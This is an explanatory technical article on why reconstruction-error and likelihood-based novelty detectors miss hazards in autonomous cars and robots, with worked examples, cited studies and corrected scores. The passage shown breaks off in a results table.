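# Why novelty detectors miss hazards: what reconstruction error and likelihood measure, and what can replace them

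## Novelty and hazard are different properties of an input

A novelty detector scores how unlike its training data an input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers attach such detectors to systems that learned their task from examples, such as the camera software of a self-driving car, the controller of a warehouse robot or an agent that runs on a language model. The system a detector is attached to is called the monitored model. There is evidence that the monitored model works on data like its training data but none that it works on other data, so it makes sense to slow down, stop or call a person when an input is unfamiliar.

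Unfamiliarity and danger are different properties of an input, so a detector that measures unfamiliarity works as a safety monitor only to the extent that the two occur together. New wallpaper in a hospital corridor may look unlike anything in a delivery robot's training data, but it is harmless. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb at a junction that a self-driving car has crossed a thousand times may be killed, even though the scene looks almost exactly like the car's training data.

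Researchers have several names for nearly the same task. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found that the terms in the title of their paper, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, are used interchangeably, even though the test set-ups differ. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution than the training data, and for most purposes an OOD detector and a novelty detector are the same thing.

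### From input to alarm

*A review of novelty detection* (2014) describes the task as one-class classification, in which engineers fit a model only to "normal" examples and then test whether a new input belongs with them. The approach suits critical systems because they produce plenty of normal data but too few failures to model. For example, a carmaker may have records of millions of kilometres of uneventful driving and hardly any crashes.

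The two classic novelty scores are reconstruction error and likelihood. For reconstruction error, engineers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, and measure how far the rebuilt version is from the original. They hope the network will rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. For likelihood, they train a generative model that assigns each input a probability density, and they treat a low density as a sign of novelty. With either score, someone has to choose how to measure the difference between inputs. Salehi and colleagues point out that two inputs can be close together in raw pixels but far apart in the features that a trained network extracts from them, so the choice of distance determines much of what the detector can respond to.

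The threshold has no natural value either. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) follows an earlier design and sets it at the 99th percentile of the reconstruction errors on the training images, so about one familiar image in a hundred triggers an alarm. With a camera that delivers ten frames a second, the detector would raise an alarm every ten seconds on average in ordinary traffic. A higher threshold would reduce these alarms, but the detector would also miss more unusual inputs.

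An alarm also needs a response to trigger. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) built a camera-guided robot that used a neural network to steer in familiar kinds of surroundings. There it drove 50% faster than a cautious baseline. Whenever an autoencoder scored the view as novel, the robot fell back on the cautious behaviour. Richter and Roy then made one of the strongest claims for novelty detection, writing that this capability lets one deploy the system in arbitrary environments "without concern for whether it has received the appropriate training".

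Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that conventional safety assurance requires engineers to have most of the safety knowledge in advance. But a car or robot in the open world keeps encountering situations that nobody anticipated. Novelty detectors are appealing because they don't need a list of dangers. A detector that weighs inputs by harm must give up some of this advantage, because it needs a source of knowledge about what is harmful.

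### Novelty, error and hazard

Novelty is a relation between an input and a body of training data. Adding the input to the training set removes the novelty without changing the situation on the road. A model error is a relation between an input and a particular model whose output for that input is wrong. A hazard is a feature of a situation that can lead to harm if the system acts as usual, so it depends on the surroundings and on what the system is about to do. ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the subject, similarly ties the potential source of harm to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, in a definition reproduced in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). On that view, the hazard is the car steering towards a roadside ravine, rather than the ravine itself.

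A network can misread a sign even when the sign is not novel to it. Hodge and colleagues imagine a traffic sign reader built for the European market. A Chinese sign would be novel to it, but it may also misread a European sign from its training images, because the settings with the best overall score happened to get that sign wrong. Cases like this are one reason why Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, want engineers to judge monitors by the errors they catch.

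Errors also differ in how hazardous they are. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira et al., 2022) points out that overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement is an error, but a less dangerous one than overlooking a pedestrian in the road. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) gives the example of two cars, one heading straight for the observer and the other driving away at a higher speed. Whether the software detects the car driving away makes no difference to safety.

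The wallpaper is novel and harmless. A mobile robot in a warehouse might meet something novel and dangerous, such as a new type of obstacle, which is another of Hodge and colleagues' examples. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo issued the recall in June 2026 after several of its cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. A closed ramp is plausibly novel to a driving system, although the recall establishes only the danger.

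An accident in January of the same year seems both familiar and dangerous. A Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, it was normal drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Nothing in that scene is unusual for a fleet that works in cities. Waymo said the car detected the child and slowed, according to The Washington Times (2026). Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* reports that it slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. If these accounts are right, the event was hazardous even though it was not novel and the car did not fail to detect the child.

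Rausch and colleagues illustrate the difference with two street images that look nearly the same. In one, the car has to stop for pedestrians using a zebra crossing, and in the other it may drive on. The right action depends on the few pixels that show what the pedestrians are doing. A detector that scores overall difference is liable to rate a pedestrian's step onto the crossing as a smaller change than new wallpaper in the corridor, which alters much of the image but not the right action. Rausch and colleagues went on to demonstrate this weakness with handwritten digits.

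Safety engineers already use a version of this grid. Under ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), they sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the goal as minimising the set of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous. "Unknown" here means unknown to the engineers, which is not quite the same as being unlike the training data. Still, known hazardous scenarios form a separate class, and engineers have to make those safer too. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) repeats the standard's caution that the size of each area in its diagram of the four classes represents the number of scenarios, not their risk.

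### Counting hazard instead of events

The same caution applies to grading detectors. A miss is a hazardous input that the detector does not flag, and a false alarm is a harmless input that it flags. By these definitions, an alarm at the wallpaper is a false alarm, even though the detector worked as designed and a novelty benchmark would count the alarm as correct.

Two common metrics, recall and AUROC, obscure the difference between novelty and hazard because they count every anomalous case equally, regardless of how much harm it could do. Recall is the share of target events that a detector flags at a given threshold. AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

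The hazard-weighted miss rate counts harm. Each event gets a hazard h, for instance the harm to expect if the system carries on as usual, and then

hazard-weighted miss rate = (sum of h over missed events) ÷ (sum of h over all events).

A hypothetical test contains 100 novel events. Ninety-five are nearly harmless, with a hazard of 0.01 each, and five are dangerous, with a hazard of 1 each, so the total hazard is 95 × 0.01 + 5 × 1 = 5.95. A detector that flags the 95 and none of the dangerous five has a recall of 95% but misses 5 of the 5.95 units of hazard, or 84%. If it scores the 95 above every normal input and the five no differently from normal inputs, its AUROC is also high, at 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. A detector that flags only the five dangerous events has a recall of 5% but misses just 16% of the hazard.

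The 84% depends on the weights. It falls to 34% if each of the harmless events has a hazard of 0.1, and to 5%, the ordinary miss rate, if all 100 events are equally hazardous. So anyone who reports a hazard-weighted figure has to justify the weights.

Road-perception researchers have tried several ways of setting hazard weights. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object around a car a criticality between 0 and 1, which combines three scores: how near the object is now (κd), how close it will pass if both keep their present velocity (κr), and how soon it will pass (κt). Each score falls from 1 to 0 along a parabola. The combined value is 1 − (1 − κd)(1 − κr)(1 − κt), so a single score of 1 makes the object fully critical. Their "safety-weighted recall" divides the criticality of the detected objects by the criticality of all objects. This is very nearly one minus the hazard-weighted miss rate,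 except that the numerator uses the detector's own estimates of position and speed.

They then ranked nine object detectors on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, by a summary score based on this recall and a similarly weighted precision. The ranking differed from the conventional one in 567 of 1,500 parameter settings under the strictest rule for matching a detection to a real object, and in 1,425 under the loosest. The differences in score could be small. In one setting, the detector with the best conventional score got 0.9264 on the new score, while another got 0.9293. Reweighting makes a large difference only when a detector's misses are concentrated among the dangerous cases, as in the invented test.

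*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street recording with nine objects, of which the software found five. Its precision was 100%, because it reported no objects that weren't there, and its recall was 55.6%. But the proposed safety score for the scene is 0, because one of the four missed objects was a cyclist, whom a collision would probably kill. A weighted share would still have given some credit for the five objects found. *EPSM* (2025), another metric for road perception, combines how necessary it is to perceive an object with how severe a collision would be.

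A detector that flags everything has a hazard-weighted miss rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of false alarms. Guerin and colleagues use three quantities: safety gain (the hazard a monitor removes), residual hazard (the hazard that remains) and availability cost (the useful work lost to alarms). Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored model, so residual hazard as a share of that total is similar to the hazard-weighted miss rate. Unlike the miss rate, however, it also depends on what happens after the alarm. Waymo says its car in Santa Monica had already reacted when it hit the child. A response that comes too late removes no hazard, and a response that is itself dangerous, such as hard braking in fast traffic, can make the safety gain negative.

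A novelty score may stand in for hazard when whatever makes an input unfamiliar also makes the monitored model fail, and that failure can cause serious harm. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a simple novelty monitor on software that finds the runway in landing images. On images with added Gaussian noise, the monitor missed no errors, but it rejected practically every image. On the uncorrupted test set, the software made errors on 20.2% of all images. The monitor caught errors on only 4.1% of all images and rejected another 15.0% that the software had handled correctly. Which outcome to expect depends on what the score responds to, and a short calculation shows this for reconstruction error.

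## What reconstruction error weighs

Engineers adjust an autoencoder until its output matches its input as closely as possible on normal images. Its bottleneck, a layer with far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, keeps it from simply copying the image, so it has to rely on regularities that normal images share. In one network that Rausch and colleagues trained, layers of 50 numbers had to carry an image of 784 pixels. For each new image, the detector averages the squared error over all pixels:

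score = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here N is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and x̂ᵢ is that pixel's brightness in the rebuilt image. The threshold is again the 99th percentile of the scores on the training images.

The idea goes back to the early 1990s. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau (1992) considered a neural network trained for autonomous driving more reliable the more accurately it could rebuild its input from its internal representation. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, built a classifier on the same principle, expecting accurate reconstructions of positive examples and poor ones of negative examples. According to Rausch and colleagues, the threshold in that work depended on the largest error on any training example. When Richter and Roy applied the method to robot navigation, they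 instead used a high percentile, which one odd training image can't distort. The method has hardly changed since. *Feature-driven anomaly flagging in obscured active galactic nucleus light curves with autoencoders* (2026) uses the mean squared error and a threshold at the 95th percentile to find galaxies whose brightness varies unusually.

A hazard can get a low score for three reasons. Its error may be large but confined to so few pixels that it barely raises the average. The autoencoder may reconstruct the hazard well, leaving little error. Or the bottleneck may drop small objects from all images, including normal ones, so that the error they cause counts as normal.

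### A small object against a change in lighting

Suppose the autoencoder leaves an object out of the rebuilt image and fills in the background behind it. The object covers k pixels and differs from the background by a contrast c, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each of the k pixels gains a squared error of c² and the other pixels gain nothing, so the object adds

k·c²/N

to the score. (Strictly, an ordinary error r under the object becomes r + c, and its square also contains 2rc. These extra terms roughly cancel if r is positive about as often as negative.)

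An illustrative detector takes images of 64×64 pixels, so N is 4,096. Normal images score 0.010 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 99th percentile, which serves as the alarm threshold, is about 0.0147. An object of 6×6 pixels with a contrast of 0.5, half the full brightness range, adds 36 × 0.25 ÷ 4,096 = 0.0022, so a typical image containing it scores 0.0122 and passes. If the whole image instead becomes brighter by 0.08 and the autoencoder doesn't rebuild the change, the score rises by 0.08² = 0.0064, so a typical image scores 0.0164 and triggers an alarm. Because normal scores vary, the detector would flag the object in about 11% of images and the brightness shift in about 81%.

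The object adds as much to this score as a uniform brightness shift of c·√(k/N), or about 0.047. An object twice as far away adds less, because it covers a quarter of the pixels. A robot approaching the 6×6 object would have to cover almost a third of the distance before the object is about 9 pixels wide and pushes a typical image over the threshold.

The brightness shift triggers an alarm only if the autoencoder fails to rebuild it. If the training images vary enough in lighting, the network may learn to reproduce the shift, which then adds little to the score. If the network rebuilds a fraction r of a change's contrast, the change's contribution to the score is multiplied by (1 − r)². For example, an object rebuilt at half its contrast adds a quarter as much as one missing from the reconstruction.

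The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) applies the method to galaxy images that also have 4,096 pixels. The median error is 0.0012, and the eight highest errors are several times as large. In one of those eight images, a bright, smooth background fills the frame around a small galaxy. The background probably causes much of the error, although an astronomer may care more about the galaxy.

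Testing a detector on large changes to the image can make it look better suited to safety work than it is. *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images* (Kratz, 2019) compared three autoencoder-based detectors on unfamiliar weather and landscapes. Two of the three were reliable on simulated roads with little variation, and all did worse on real roads. Both kinds of novelty alter much of the image, so even good results would be weak evidence that a detector can notice a small obstacle.

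In *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2021) tested detectors on both large and small hazards. They used simulated drone flights through tunnels, real drone flights in a factory and recordings from a wheeled robot in corridors. Their basic detector shrank each 512×512 frame to 64×64 and reconstructed the whole image. Other versions reconstructed 64×64 patches and combined the patch scores into one score for the frame. The table gives the AUROC for six hazards, and its last column shows the results for patches taken from the full-resolution frame.

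| Hazard | Whole frame, shrunk | Full-resolution patches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mist | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Person | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Water puddle | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Screws and bolts on the floor | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Tape stretched between walls | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Cable hanging from the ceiling | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The whole-frame detector separated mist from normal frames almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on screws and tape. Mantegazza and colleagues scored frames by the mean absolute error, to which a small object adds k·c/N. This formula is different, but it also divides the object's error by the size of the image. Shrinking the frame reduces the object's contrast as well. Averaging over blocks of 8×8 pixels cuts the contrast of a one-pixel-wide cable from 0.5 to about 0.06 before the autoencoder receives the image.

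In a recorded flight, the same kind of detector did raise an alarm at the tape, after a long stretch of mist. The AUROC of 0.48 over the whole test set is better evidence of how well such a detector works than one successful flight.

### Anomalies that the autoencoder rebuilds

Engineers train the autoencoder to rebuild normal images well, but nothing in that training requires it to rebuild other images badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) revisits a proof that a linear autoencoder can perfectly rebuild inputs that are arbitrarily far from all its training data.

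A linear autoencoder multiplies the input by one matrix to get a short code and by another to get the reconstruction. When fully trained, it is equivalent to principal component analysis, which keeps the d directions in which the training data vary most. Let these directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1, be the columns of a matrix V. An input x, written as a row of numbers with the training average subtracted, has the code xV and the reconstruction xVVᵀ. Now pick any code z and let the input be a = zVᵀ. Its reconstruction is

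aVVᵀ = zVᵀVVᵀ = zVᵀ = a,

because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The error is exactly zero, however large z is. To finish the proof, one starts at the edge of the training data and increases z outwards, which takes a as far as one likes from every training example.

For instance, if all training points lie on the line y = x between (0, 0) and (1, 1), a network can compress each point to one number and rebuild it exactly. The same network also rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly. But it rebuilds (1, 0), which is much closer to the data, as (0.5, 0.5), with a mean squared error of 0.25. The error depends only on a point's distance from the line, not on where along the line it lies.

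Practical autoencoders aren't linear, so Bouman and Heskes trained small nonlinear ones on artificial two-variable data that formed one cluster, two clusters or a curved band. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, rebuilt some points well outside the data almost perfectly. In one case the error there was lower than in much of the region the training data occupied. This is probably because no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network behaves like a linear one there. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, avoided this problem when the data formed a single cluster, but with two clusters they left a band of low error in the gap between them.

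For images, Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They searched the possible codes for places with a low error and decoded one of them into an image. It resembled none of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014, while the best-rebuilt training image had an error of 8.47. A network trained on 0s and 1s gave a similar result, with an error of 0.022 for a blend of the two digits and a minimum of 1.61 on the training images. (With pixel values between 0 and 1 a true average couldn't exceed 1, so these errors are presumably sums over pixels. The comparison holds either way.)

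Bouman and Heskes deliberately searched for these images, so their experiments show that blind spots exist but not how often real hazards fall into them. The blind spots also varied with the choice of digits and the random starting values, and some disappeared and returned during training. Finding none in one version of a detector is therefore weak evidence that the next version has none. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such images before relying on a detector. With larger bottlenecks, engineers could no longer check every code on a grid and would need an optimisation method for the search.

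There is evidence of the same failure with real images. *Improved anomaly detection by training an autoencoder with skip connections* (Collin and De Vleeschouwer, 2020) reports that autoencoders for factory inspection often rebuild the defects they should remove. The mist in the robot tests is an even clearer case. Close up, a patch of mist has so little contrast that the network can rebuild it more easily than a patch of normal wall. With full-resolution patches, a misty frame scored lower than a normal one about nine times out of ten.

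### Small objects missing from every reconstruction

The squared error affects training as well as scoring. Leaving the 6×6 object out of a reconstruction raises the error by only 0.0022 on each training image that contains it, so training does little to make the bottleneck encode the object. The few internal units in Pomerleau's driving network came to encode the position and orientation of features that appeared often and consistently in the training images, and they could not represent all the details of an arbitrary input.

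A linear autoencoder keeps the directions with the most variance, which we can estimate roughly. If the object appears at a fixed place in half of the training images, it accounts for a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × k·c² = 2.25. Lighting that varies across the whole image with a standard deviation of 0.05 accounts for 4,096 × 0.05² = 10.24. The autoencoder therefore encodes the lighting first and may have no dimensions left for the object. An object that appears in different places is even harder to encode, because its variance is spread over many directions.

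Suppose most of the training images show a pedestrian on the pavement who is too small for the network to reconstruct. The resulting error is then part of the normal scores that engineers used to compute the threshold. If a pedestrian of the same size and contrast appears in the road instead, the score stays the same. Looking at the error map, which shows the error at each pixel, instead of the average doesn't solve this problem, because the map has a bright spot either way. For much the same reason, small objects can also disappear from world models, which are networks that predict an agent's next observations.

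### What changes to the pixel error can fix

One way to avoid the problem with averaging is to score only the worst pixels. *Tensor-to-Tensor Models with Fast Iterated Sum Features* (2025) uses the mean of the ten largest values in a 28×28 error map. In the illustrative case, each pixel of the missing object has an error of about 0.25, so the ten-pixel score would be about 0.25 regardless of image size. But normal images also have pixels with large errors. If the network reconstructs a sharp edge one pixel out of place, and the edge has a contrast of 0.5, a row of harmless pixels also gets an error of 0.25. As Collin and De Vleeschouwer note, training on the mean squared error encourages blurry reconstructions, which raise the error on intact parts of an image. The threshold has to be higher to allow for these errors, so a faint change over the whole image, such as thin mist, would be easy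 to miss.

If engineers divide the 64×64 image into 16 patches and the object falls within one of them, it adds 0.035 to that patch's score, sixteen times what it added to the whole image's. But each frame now has 16 chances of a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate per patch, about 15% of normal frames would trigger an alarm if the patches were independent. To return to 1% per frame, engineers would have to set each patch's threshold at about the 99.94th percentile. Mantegazza and colleagues avoided this by combining the patch scores, for example by averaging them, but averaging dilutes a small object's effect again. That may be why the patches helped so little with screws. The network also can't recognise a large-scale change like mist from a small patch.

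*Unsupervised anomaly detection in MeV ultrafast electron diffraction* (2025) also computes errors tile by tile. It fits one distribution to the errors of normal images and another to those of anomalous images, then uses both to convert the errors into a probability that an image is normal. A threshold such as 0.5 then has a clear meaning, but fitting the second distribution takes more anomalous examples than rare hazards usually provide.

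Another option is to compare each pixel's error with the usual error at that position. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025) does this for spectrograms (images of sound) of recordings made inside electric cars. It marks a pixel if the error is more than three standard deviations from that pixel's average on healthy recordings. If the errors followed a bell curve, a 64×64 image would have about 11 marked pixels by chance alone. The comparison helps where some positions are always hard to rebuild, but each position must represent the same thing in every image. That is true of frequencies in a spectrogram but not of the view from a moving robot. In the paper, one type of fault, modulation, left no distinct trace in the marked pixels because the model barely distinguished it from healthy sound.

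The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images by their brightness, contrast and pattern. It can detect a change in pattern that barely affects the pixel values, which helps with faint defects. Collin and De Vleeschouwer acknowledge that training autoencoders with SSIM has worked better than training them with squared error. They did not use it because it requires greyscale images and has several settings to tune, usually using real defects, which are rarely available in advance.

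None of these scores can detect an anomaly that the network reconstructs accurately. A tighter bottleneck may help. Rausch and colleagues greatly reduced misses on unfamiliar digits with a narrower, reshaped network, but Bouman and Heskes's network could still miss anomalies with a bottleneck of only two numbers. A tighter bottleneck also leaves less room for small objects in normal images. Mantegazza and colleagues found that a larger bottleneck lowered the error on both normal and anomalous frames, and that an intermediate size of 16 separated the two best in all three settings.

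Collin and De Vleeschouwer tried the opposite approach and added skip connections, which carry fine detail around the bottleneck. On their own, these lowered the average AUROC for recognising defective products from 0.74 to 0.62 because the network had learned to copy its input, defects included. They then painted artificial stains on the training images and trained the network to remove them, which raised the AUROC to 0.89, the largest improvement among these repairs. Low-contrast defects still left small reconstruction errors. Measuring how much 30 randomly varied reconstructions disagreed made such defects easier to locate, since the disagreement doesn't depend on contrast. However, this measure was worse for deciding whether a product was defective at all, with an AUROC of 0.83.

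### Why the repairs leave out harm

The repaired scores still depend only on the input, its reconstructions and statistics from the training data. Harm also depends on what the robot is and what it is about to do. Mantegazza and colleagues give the example of screws on a corridor floor, which can puncture a robot's inflated tyres but don't matter to a drone. If both robots used the same camera view and autoencoder, they would get the same score, whether the detector averaged the errors, took the largest or compared patches. A child and a cardboard box that cover the same number of pixels with the same contrast can also get the same score, even though hitting the child would be far worse.

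Mantegazza and colleagues defend treating everything unusual as a potential hazard when a failure would be much worse than the effort of avoiding it. Their example is a drone that inspects kilometres of aqueduct tunnel out of contact with its operators. If it turns back for no reason, the operators can tell it to ignore the oddity next time, whereas a crash destroys both the drone and the record of what went wrong. That is a good reason to set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms. But a lower threshold doesn't change how the detector ranks images. With an AUROC of 0.48 for the tape, the drone would have to turn back at about half of normal frames to catch about half of those with tape.

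## What likelihood weighs

A likelihood monitor flags an input when a generative model assigns it a low probability density. This avoids one weakness of reconstruction error. An autoencoder can perfectly rebuild inputs arbitrarily far from its training data, but a density can't stay high indefinitely as inputs get farther from that data, because it has to integrate to 1 over all possible inputs.

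The argument for using likelihood to catch hazards goes like this:

1. Hazardous inputs are rare in the training data.
2. Rare inputs have a low density.
3. The model's density is close to the true density.
4. So a threshold on the model's density catches hazardous inputs.

Some hazards, such as the school drop-off scene in Santa Monica, aren't rare. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that researchers often allow anomalies some probability under the data distribution. Engineers may even make hazards common on purpose, by adding thousands of near misses to the training data so that the driving software learns to handle them. If they then fit the density model to the same data, near misses become less likely to trigger an alarm. Even if all three premises were true, the threshold would still flag everything rare and harmless, such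 as the new wallpaper.

### The likelihood paradox

Researchers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) ÷ D, where D is the number of values in the input. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The unit comes from data compression. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values, so if a model assigns it 3 bits per dimension, a program could in principle use the model to compress the image to about 3 × 3,072 = 9,216 bits.

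Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns an image into a noise vector of the same size through reversible steps, so the image's density can be calculated exactly. They then used the trained model to score photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They also trained a Glow on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives average bits per dimension.

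| Trained on | Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

Both models assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images than to their training images, which is the likelihood paradox. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between new photographs and house numbers adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, so a typical house number has about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical photograph.

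The whole histogram of house numbers is shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few odd images can't explain the result. Nalisnick and colleagues also found the paradox in two other kinds of generative model and in flows trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign CIFAR-10 photographs higher likelihoods than house numbers.

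The photograph model is much worse than guessing at detecting novelty. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 0.083 for house numbers with their own Glow model in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. Flagging images with high likelihoods instead of low ones would fix this case, but it would miss images of random noise, which flagging low likelihoods separates perfectly.

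### High density with little probability

Either the models estimate the density incorrectly, or even a correct density is a poor measure of how rare an input is. There is good evidence for both explanations.

The probability that an input comes from some region is the region's average density times its volume, and with thousands of dimensions the volume can matter more. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) illustrates this with a bell-curve distribution centred on a uniformly grey image, with every pixel value varying independently with standard deviation σ. The grey image has the highest density, but nearly every image drawn from the distribution lies about σ√D from it, where D is the number of pixel values, because thousands of small deviations add up. The grey image's log density exceeds that of a typical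 sample by D/2 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension. A likelihood monitor would therefore rate the grey image as the most normal image possible, even though the distribution practically never produces it.

Something similar may be true of house numbers, since the model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like them. If the photographs and the house numbers each filled a box in 3,072 dimensions, and the house-number box were less than 47% as wide as the other in every direction, its smaller volume would more than cancel its likelihood advantage of 1.075 bits per dimension.

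Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, connect this to the number of ways an image can vary. Simple images can vary in only a few ways, so they lie close to a low-dimensional surface, where the density can be very high even though the total probability is very small. Their detector combines the likelihood with an estimate of the surface's local dimension.

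### What the models learn about images

Serrà and colleagues attribute the paradox to how easily an image compresses. They scored twelve image collections with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, and single-colour images had the highest likelihoods while random noise had the lowest. In a controlled test, they averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. Across all the collections, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed file size was below −0.9 with each of three standard compressors. They conclude that compressed file size alone would detect novelty about as well as the likelihood does.

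Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the failure of likelihood to the background of an input. They divide an input into a background part and a semantic part, which contains the patterns specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, the input's log-likelihood is the sum of their log-likelihoods, and a large background dominates the sum. In their main example, a model trained on the genomes of known bacteria separated them from unknown bacteria with an AUROC of only 0.626. Its likelihoods depended heavily on the proportion of G and C in a DNA sequence, which can be similar in known and unknown species.

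*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines the mechanism inside the flows. Each step of a flow changes some of the pixels, often every other one in a checkerboard pattern, using a prediction based on the rest. The more accurate the prediction, the more the step can add to the likelihood. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any image, so a flow trained only on clothing could also predict pixels in handwritten digits from their neighbours. The flows had enough capacity to distinguish two sets of images, and learned to do so when explicitly trained to assign one a high likelihood and the other a low one, but ordinary training on one set didn't teach them the distinction.

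These explanations overlap. A large plain background compresses well because its pixels resemble their neighbours. The explanations also suggest why a hazard may barely change the likelihood. A pedestrian's pixels are about equally easy to predict from their neighbours whether the pedestrian is in the road or on the pavement.

*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same paradox, already seen with images and DNA, in a speech synthesis model. The paper notes that averaging over many dimensions can mask a local fault such as one mispronounced sound, much as averaging over pixels hides a small object from an autoencoder.

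### Corrected scores

One way to repair the score is to subtract the part of the likelihood that reflects simplicity. Serrà and colleagues use

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the size of the compressed image file and both terms are in bits per dimension. The score is high if the model needs many more bits for an image than an all-purpose compressor does. With Glow, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. The improvement was smaller for CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar in style to those of CIFAR-10 but show other kinds of objects. There the corrected score reached 0.736 with Glow and only 0.535 with another model, PixelCNN++. For a safety monitor this is the more relevant test, because a hazardous scene often looks like a normal one in everything except its content.

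Ren and colleagues subtract the log-likelihood under a second model:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x).

The second model, p₀, has the same architecture but is trained on data in which some of the letters or pixel values, usually 10–20%, have been replaced at random. The replacements destroy specific patterns but preserve the background statistics. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the ratio, and a low ratio indicates novelty.

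The typicality score flags likelihoods that are unusual in either direction:

T(x) = |−log p(x) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p over familiar data. Nalisnick and colleagues designed the test mainly for batches of inputs. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) gives this version for single inputs. It can't detect a hazard whose likelihood happens to be ordinary.

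Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, Q that of unfamiliar ones and p the model. Then

average log p under P − average log p under Q = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

H is entropy, which is higher for more varied and complex data. KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution and is never negative. The left side should be positive, but if the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the familiar ones, H(Q) − H(P) can make it negative even when the model fits P well.

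Their method, SPEM, raises the entropy of unfamiliar images by adding noise to them. Since nobody knows in advance which images are unfamiliar, SPEM first uses a pretrained network to compare the features of each input with those of the training images. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of α(1 − λ) to every pixel value, where λ is the highest similarity found and α is a fixed setting, so less familiar images get more noise. Finally, it computes the likelihood of the noisy image.

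The table shows AUROCs that Kim and Yoon measured on four of their ten pairs of datasets, with the familiar set named first.

| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | Faces, CIFAR-10 | Digits, clothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Complexity-corrected | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
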